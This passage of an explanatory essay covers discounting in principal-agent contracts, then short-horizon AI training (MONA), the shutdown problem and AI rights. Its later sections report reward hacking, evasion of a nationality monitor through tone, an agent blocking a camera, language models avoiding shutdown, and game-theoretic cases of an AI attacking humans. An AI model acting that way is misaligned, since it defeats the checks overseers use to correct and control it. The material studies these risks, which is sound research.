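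The mistake is to give each principal the same weight every year. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, prove that an agent with constant discount factors to serve will stick to its plan only if it multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor every year. In the hotel, Alice's weight relative to Bob's must double each year. Compare expanding now with waiting one more year, which always costs Alice 0.67 and gives Bob 1.67 as they see it at that moment:

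| Year | Alice's weight for each 1 of Bob's | Weighted cost to Alice | Gain to Bob | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | Wait |
| Second | 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | Wait |
| Third | 4 | 2.67 | 1.67 | Expand |

This reproduces the original plan and requires the agent to store only one number per principal. Pitis reaches the same rule for AI systems that serve several people. He also proves that an agent with fixed weights can't, in general, simultaneously be rational under uncertainty, keep to its plans, and be indifferent whenever all its principals are.

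Shifting weights also create a problem. After ten years Alice would count 1,024 times as much as Bob, so in a longer relationship with more choices to make, Bob might reasonably object that he never agreed to have his interests count for almost nothing. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the agent mixes a little of the original weighting back in at each step. In a variant of his example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, this lets the first day's planner keep 3.198 of a possible 3.200, and later preferences still take over eventually.

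People who choose for groups show similar reversals. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, asked laboratory participants to act as planners for others. Three quarters favoured the present in a way that leads to broken plans, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. The paper also proves that any efficient method of combining different time preferences must be inconsistent over time unless one person's preferences decide the outcome. Millner and Heal point out, however, that the proof assumes the weight on each person's preferences stays the same from year to year.

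### Paying an agent to stay honest

With one principal, the usual problem is that the agent can take its pay without doing the work. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) studies this when both sides have the same discount factor. The principal honours the current round's terms but can leave before the next round, while the agent can break the agreement at any time.

Suppose an employer pays a worker at the start of each round. Each hour of work produces output worth 1, and the effort of working h hours lowers the worker's payoff by h²/20. A worker who shirks keeps that round's pay but loses the job, and then gets 2.25 per round elsewhere. Both discount factors are 0.6. The table compares the employer's most profitable constant terms with an arrangement that raises pay after the first round.

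| | Constant terms | Higher pay later |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in every round | 6 | 9 |
| Pay in round one | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Pay in later rounds | 5.25 | 9 |
| Worker's discounted total | 8.63 | 8.63 |
| Employer's discounted total | 1.88 | 3.75 |

The worker is equally well off either way, and the employer's total doubles. A worker who shirks would lose better pay later, so the employer gets nine hours of work instead of six for the same first-round pay.

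Ray proves that every efficient agreement of this kind eventually reaches the terms that are best for the agent. Promised pay discourages shirking in every round before it arrives, whereas a shirker keeps today's pay. The two can therefore gain by delaying more of the agent's reward, as long as the principal still expects to profit later. The principal's bargaining power affects only how long the early phase lasts and how much the principal earns during it. If an employer must always pay at least the cost of the worker's effort, hours rise over several rounds while pay barely covers that effort, and then pay jumps. Loans to a borrower who might default grow in the same way. When both sides are patient enough, shirking isn't tempting and the timing of rewards matters much less.

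### Why an impatient agent costs more

Deferring pay was free in that example because both sides valued next round's money equally. Now suppose the employer's discount factor is 0.9 and the worker's is still 0.6. A promise of 10 next round costs the employer 9 in today's terms but is worth only 6 to the worker. *Implications of unequal discounting in dynamic contracting* (Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral, 2020) shows that, in general, a promise of x for the next round costs the principal δ_P·x and lets it cut today's pay by at most δ_A·x, where δ_P and δ_A are the principal's and agent's discount factors. The gap compounds with delay, so giving this worker 1 in today's value by paying five rounds from now would cost the employer about 7.6 in today's terms.

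Lehrer and Pauzner's logic of trade implies that the impatient side should be paid early, while Ray's logic implies that the agent should be paid late. Opp and Zhu (2015), in *Impatience versus Incentives*, combine these arguments and find that the best long-term contracts with an impatient agent generally alternate between favouring the principal and favouring the agent, even without randomness. An earlier version, *Impatience vs. incentives* (Zhu and Opp, 2014), adds that the terms settle down if one of the two forces dominates.

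Krasikov and colleagues find permanent inefficiency when the agent also has private information. In their model, a small firm gets capital from a more patient supplier that can't see how productive the firm is. The supplier gives an unproductive firm less capital than would be efficient, so that a productive firm gains less by pretending to be unproductive. This shortfall would fade away if the two were equally patient, but here it never does, and a new cycle of shortfalls starts after every productive spell. They also cite work showing that taxes on labour and capital stay above zero forever when politicians are less patient than citizens.

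### How long to wait before paying

A principal may accept the cost of delaying an agent's pay because later outcomes give better evidence of what the agent did. Suppose a bank's loan officer can save 1 unit of effort by skipping the background checks on a loan. The loan's chance of going bad each year is 10% with the checks and 20% without them. The bank promises a bonus if the loan is still good after a set number of years, just large enough to make the checks worthwhile for the officer. The bank's discount factor is 0.95.

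| Bonus paid after | Cost to the bank if the officer's δ is 0.9 | Cost if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| 3 years | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 30.6 |

One good year is weak evidence of the officer's care, so a bonus paid after one year has to be large and often rewards luck. The cheapest delay is ten years for the more patient officer and three years for the less patient one. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyses this trade-off between better evidence and the agent's impatience in general. Requiring banks to defer bonuses may therefore not make lending more careful. *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014) finds that a compulsory delay can raise or lower diligence, depending on how important it is that the agent also brings in new business.

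An agent can also make today's results look good in ways that harm later ones, for example by cutting maintenance. The best contract in Zhu (2018), *Myopic Agency*, pays more for a good result the longer the run of good results before it. Neglect tends to break the run, so the agent stands to lose more from neglect as the run grows. A firm can implement this with a "bonus bank", which holds back part of each bonus and pays it out later.

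Some agents don't foresee how impatient they will be. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Incentives for procrastinators* (1999) finds that the best scheme for people who put off tasks typically includes a penalty that grows with delay. A principal can also exploit such agents. In *Long-Term Employment Relations when Agents are Present Biased*, the employer offers workers an attractive contract that they expect to choose in the future and a poorer one that they choose now. Later, they choose the poorer one again. The employer can keep them worse off than they would be in another job because they still expect to switch to the better contract.

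### Sending a patient agent to negotiate

A principal may want an agent more patient than itself. Suppose a principal with a discount factor of 0.4 bargains over a fixed sum with an opponent whose discount factor is 0.9. By Rubinstein's formula, the principal gets about 16% if it makes the first offer, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would get about 53% in its place. If the opponent accepts at once, the principal collects the gain without waiting.

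The opponent accepts only if it believes that the agent is patient and that the principal won't interfere. If the opponent holds out for two rounds to find out, a final share of 53% is worth only about 8% to the principal, half of what the principal could have had by bargaining for itself.

Patience can also lead an agent to make deals that its principal wouldn't want. In Agranov and colleagues' matching game, a patient player lets an impatient partner take the payoff of 6 for two rounds and takes it from then on. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would value this schedule at 5.05 per round. A principal with a discount factor of 0.3 would value it at only 1.45 and would prefer turn-taking, which is worth 2.15 to the principal even if the partner goes first. Like the agent that expanded the hotel at once, this agent would give up present gains that its principal wants.

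Levine and colleagues found that impatience can be an advantage in negotiation where agreements rest on threats of punishment. The tribute in the prisoner's dilemma is such an agreement. Suppose two principals both have a discount factor of 0.9, and each can send an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.4. If exactly one agent is impatient, the agents settle on the alternating tribute described earlier. The table shows the principals' normalised payoffs, with the row principal's first.

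| | Other sends a patient agent | Other sends an impatient agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sends a patient agent** | 3, 3 | 1.58, 3.95 |
| **Sends an impatient agent** | 3.95, 1.58 | 1, 1 |

Each principal wants to be the only one with an impatient agent. If both have one, neither agent can commit to cooperating and both principals get a payoff of 1. Using an impatient agent also fails if the principal can overrule it, because the other side would then refuse the tribute and wait for the patient principal to do so.

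In Krasikov and colleagues' capital-supply model, whether the principal (the supplier) prefers a myopic or a patient agent (the firm) depends on how often the firm's productivity changes. If productivity rarely changes, the firm's private information is valuable and the supplier prefers a myopic firm, which demands less for revealing it. If productivity changes often, the supplier prefers a patient firm, which will pay more up front for future business.

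A principal can set an AI agent's horizon with a one-sentence instruction, as Keppo and colleagues did with their pricing agents. Without one, the model follows its default behaviour, which may not suit a user who wants only points. Claude Opus 4.6 usually returned cooperation even in the last of Affonso's ten rounds, but it always made the selfish choice in the diner's dilemma when Shi and colleagues told it to maximise its outcome. The agents in these experiments didn't have principals with their own time preferences, so the results can't show whether a model would notice that a client like Bob is impatient and plan accordingly.

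### What each side has to believe

An agent who works now for a later reward depends on the principal still wanting the relationship when the reward is due. In the employment example, the employer earns 3.75 in the first round and nothing after that. If it could hire a new worker for free, it would dismiss the first one after a round and make the same promise to the next. Workers who foresaw this wouldn't believe the promise. Ray's conclusion still holds if finding and training a replacement is expensive enough (at least 3.75 in this example), or if future workers can see how the employer treated earlier ones.

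A more patient principal can make larger believable promises. Suppose an employer earns 2 per round from a relationship after paying everything it owes, and would lose these profits if it withheld a bonus. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future profits are worth 18 today, so it will pay a bonus of up to 18. At 0.4, they are worth only 1.33.

Chou, Itoh and Chen (2018), in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Hidden Action and Unequal Discounting*, find that a sufficiently patient principal can rely on a steady bonus. An impatient principal can't, because the agent wouldn't believe the promise to pay it. If the agent is patient, the principal can instead use penalties that the agent pays after bad results. The agent will pay them only if the job is worth keeping, so the principal may have to give the agent a larger share of the gains. In their contracts, the salary and penalties rise over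 time while the bonus falls, so the contract depends increasingly on the agent's promises.

Workers often can't tell how much an employer values the relationship, and a firm may already be planning to close the factory and move. According to Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, a principal with the bargaining power and good outside opportunities wants to understate those opportunities so that workers believe its promises and work hard, and then to break the promises. A worker who relies on a deferred bonus therefore needs evidence that the firm plans to stay, of a kind that a firm about to leave wouldn't provide.

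An agent's partner also has to consider the principal's horizon. Suppose a patient agent agrees to steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of a principal with a discount factor of 0.4. The principal would gain more by defecting, so it would like to take back control. The partner can rely on the agent's patience only if the principal can't easily overrule or replace the agent. Each side also needs to know that the other knows this, since Maor and Solan showed that accurate private estimates of a partner's patience aren't enough for cooperation. An agent with a public mandate for a fixed term is therefore easier to trust than one whose principal has only given it private assurances.

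## Should AI agents be built with short horizons?

A developer who trains an AI agent chooses how far into the future the agent's rewards extend. An agent that is rewarded only for its current action gains nothing from a harmful scheme whose benefits come later, so some researchers favour short horizons. Others want AI systems to have more at stake in the future, because later rewards and punishments keep partners cooperating in most repeated games.

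### Replacing later rewards with approval

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. In the ordinary version, an action gets credit for

r₁ + δr₂ + δ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the current step and the other terms are rewards for later steps. This is how agents learn to plan. They can also learn to earn high rewards in ways their designers wouldn't want, which researchers call reward hacking.

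Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent reward hacks that take several steps, which people may not recognise because each step can look harmless. Their method, whose name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", sets δ to 0 and adds a new term, so an action gets credit for

r₁ + the overseer's approval.

The approval is an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, but it has to judge the action without seeing its results. An agent can still learn long plans this way, as long as the overseer recognizes how each step helps.

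Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy and thorough tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the program will pass all of the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. With δ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.9 either way, so the agent has no reason to make its own later work easier.

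### What MONA prevented and what it cost

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Another model graded its tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but its code did better on those tests, although both methods scored each step the same way.

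In another experiment, the model screened invented loan applications. It rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the monitor's penalties but conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. The MONA agent did about as well as it could without using nationality, and the change barely affected it.

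The last experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent can score twice by first blocking the camera with one of the two boxes, which is worth doing if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over many steps blocked the camera, while the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval very inaccurate, a fully myopic agent often failed the task, but an agent with a slightly longer horizon could still solve it without blocking the camera.

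The main drawback is that an agent can't learn good strategies its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 and developed it for future systems far more capable than humans. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that looks up the expected test answers.

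### Should governments restrict long-term planners?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that an agent trained to maximise its reward over a long period has a reason to remove people's control over it, since people might withhold the reward. They extend the argument to other agents that plan far ahead. They think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, because a patient agent can behave well during a test to get a better opportunity later, much as a self-interested seller imitates an honest one. They would therefore ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

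A regulator would need some way to tell how patient an agent is. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. These sequences are easier to observe than patience, but they don't measure it. An agent can work alone for a week and still attach no value to anything that happens after it finishes.

### Patience and shutdown

Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether someone shuts it down later. Suppose an agent wants to discover facts and would rather discover 101 in the next round than 50 in this one. If someone is about to shut it down after this round, it will give up the 50 facts to stay on for another round and discover the 101.

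Suppose the agent expects to discover 100 facts in every future round if it stays on. Those facts are worth as much to it as 100·δ/(1 − δ) facts today, so it would give up at most that many to prevent the shutdown.

| Discount factor | Most the agent would give up now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 facts |
| 0.5 | 100 facts |
| 0.9 | 900 facts |
| 0.99 | 9,900 facts |

The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does in each round and when it shuts down, and that it will sometimes accept less now for more later. The result also applies to an agent that would rather stop, which will accept a loss to bring about its own shutdown.

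Thornley finds the idea of training impatient agents promising, but notes that an agent unwilling to give up anything now for a later gain would be of little use. MONA training is meant to make agents useful without making them patient. A MONA agent might pass up 50 facts now for 101 later because its overseer approves, and it would have no similar reason to interfere with its off switch. If the training works as intended, the theorem doesn't apply to the agent, because its preferences depend on approval as well as facts.

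An agent can also avoid the shutdown problem by having no preference between some options. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents learn to choose at random among the available lifespans and to do as well as possible within each one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for agents with incomplete preferences.

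Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. An ordinary agent that could collect one coin in a short life or 100 in a long one would collect 100, while an agent built this way would choose at random and average 50.5. It could still respond to grim trigger, which makes later rounds worse without changing their number, but a threat to switch it off would have no effect.

Thorstad's other objection is to a different theorem of Thornley's, but it also applies to patience. An agent that cares about harm may want to comply with a shutdown request, because the request is evidence that carrying on would do harm. Impatience can make such an agent less willing to shut down. Suppose it expects to discover 100 facts in each of the next nine rounds and then, in the tenth, cause damage that it counts as a loss of 2,000 facts. At a discount factor of 0.9, the facts are worth about 551 today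 and the damage about 697, so it prefers to shut down. At 0.5, the facts are worth about 100 and the damage about 2, so it prefers to carry on.

Thornley doubts that developers could be sure they had made an agent's reluctance to interfere with shutdown strong and general enough. An agent trained not to block the shutdown button might still talk people out of pressing it or build a decoy.

Other theorems differ on how much patience matters. Krakovna and Kramar, as Thorstad reports, consider an agent in a situation it never met in training. If the agent is patient enough, every set of goals that favours shutdown can be matched with an equally likely set that favours staying on, and adding more ways to stay on makes shutdown even less likely. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the matched sets are equally likely, since an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal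 an albino one either. A theorem by Turner and colleagues, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses, ranks shutdown last or tied for last at any discount rate, which gives less reason to think that impatience would help.

Language models have also resisted shutdown for reasons that may have little to do with patience, such as trying to finish a task. Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

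### An agent with nothing to lose

Short horizons also remove a reason to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger deters defection only by a player with a discount factor of at least 0.5. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, a myopic agent accepts any offer because it places no value on a better offer later. A patient opponent who makes the first offer can take nearly the whole sum, and the agent's principal bears the loss.

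People who deal with a short-sighted agent can sometimes rely on the lasting organisation behind it, which has a reputation to protect. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect rules that hold people responsible for AI systems to fail once those systems can operate without human oversight. They propose giving advanced AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. It would then have something to lose, and courts could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business.

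Their model starts with a prisoner's dilemma between humans and an AI. Each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Trade would give each side 3 per round. Courts can make even a myopic trader keep an ordinary contract, but they can't enforce a promise not to attack, because there might be no court left afterwards. Peace therefore depends on the total value of future trade, which exceeds 5,000 after 1,667 rounds.

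### How patient would a peaceful AI have to be?

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But no number of rounds is enough for an AI with a discount factor of 0.999, because trading forever is worth only 3,000 to it. The discount factor has to be above 0.9994. An AI that trades once a day must therefore value a gain a year from now at more than about 80% of the same gain today. More frequent trade would require less patience if each trade remained as valuable.

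A short-sighted AI might not attack at once, despite what this seems to imply, because a real attack would probably take time to prepare. Suppose preparation takes 100 rounds, during which the AI can't trade, and the attack then always succeeds. An AI with a discount factor below about 0.96 would rather trade, because the prize is too far away. Above about 0.9994 it would also trade, because it values the long future of trade more than the prize. Between those values, where its effective horizon is roughly 24 to 1,560 rounds, it would attack. Shortening a very patient AI's horizon somewhat could therefore make it more dangerous. If the AI could trade while it prepared, even a short-sighted one would have little reason not to attack.

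Each side also has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein point out that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than 5,000. If trade is worth V in total, a side should trade only if it thinks the probability that the other will trade is at least 1,000/(V − 4,000). That threshold is 99.9% at 1,667 rounds, 50% at 2,000 rounds, and about 17% when trade is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help build this trust by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

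The game must also have no known end. An AI would lose its reason to trade if it could win a conflict with almost no losses, or if people had nothing left to offer it. If both sides could see that point coming, cooperation might break down before they reached it. Because property could help an AI reach that point, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they advise against giving them general rights to privacy or to copy themselves.

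Developers can't easily combine this proposal with short horizons, because a bank account gives an AI no reason to behave unless the AI cares about what it could buy later.

### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted behaviour?

Short horizons can leave agents open to exploitation. The clearest evidence comes from Meulemans and colleagues' small networks, where agents trained to look only one game ahead gave in to extortion by agents trained to look further.

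The length of the examples used in training also affects later behaviour. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that operate a computer by typing commands, trained at horizons labelled from 4K to 16K. The 4K agents tended to give up too early. The 16K agents were best at recovering from setbacks, but they often kept working on finished solutions until they broke them. On one task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts, averaging 13 turns, and the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight, averaging 23. The samples are small, and persistence on a task isn't the same as valuing the distant future.

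Myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models learn to predict one piece of text at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. A model may also have acquired a character earlier in training that leads it to pursue long-term goals, whatever its later rewards. Even a perfectly myopic agent can stumble into a long-term scheme if the first step happens to be rewarded immediately. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, so the horizon alone doesn't determine how well a plan turns out.

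The language-model tasks used to test MONA had only two steps, so the results can't show how an agent trained with it would behave over a week of work. Instructions might also lengthen the agent's horizon. Keppo and colleagues got pricing agents to act more or less patiently by changing only the prompt, and someone could tell a model trained with MONA to maximise profit over ten years.

### Can an overseer look ahead for the agent?

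Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds a best strategy if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible strategy would earn. If the approval is instead based on how an expert would continue, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

These theorems assume that the overseer can predict what follows each action, which in a repeated game includes how the partner will respond. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and the overseer has a discount factor of 0.9. The overseer expects 3 in every later round after cooperation, worth 27 today, and 1 in every later round after defection, worth 9. When approval is added to the agent's immediate payoff, cooperating earns 3 + 27 = 30 and defecting earns 5 + 9 = 14, so a myopic agent learns to cooperate. But if the overseer wrongly thinks that the partner will forgive any defection, defecting earns 5 + 27 = 32, and the agent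 learns to defect.

Letting the overseer see what happens and correct its approval would remove much of MONA's protection, because it would reward the agent for results. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan experiment by basing approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries because doing so now raised its approval. The overseer can still use slow and expensive methods, such as a research team or a prediction market, to decide what to approve.

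The same problem could arise in ordinary practice. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built for long tasks, describes a growing reliance on rewarding individual steps, because a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped. Rewarding individual steps resembles MONA, but in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments it didn't prevent reward hacking when agents also got credit for later rewards.

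Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA with two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA agents to keep competing. Both kinds ended up competing, though the ordinary agents first tried several ways to coordinate, including coded opening bids, without settling on one. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once and consider the result inconclusive. If the agents had learned to take turns, the seller would have earned less, so a short horizon could be an advantage where cooperation between agents hurts other people.
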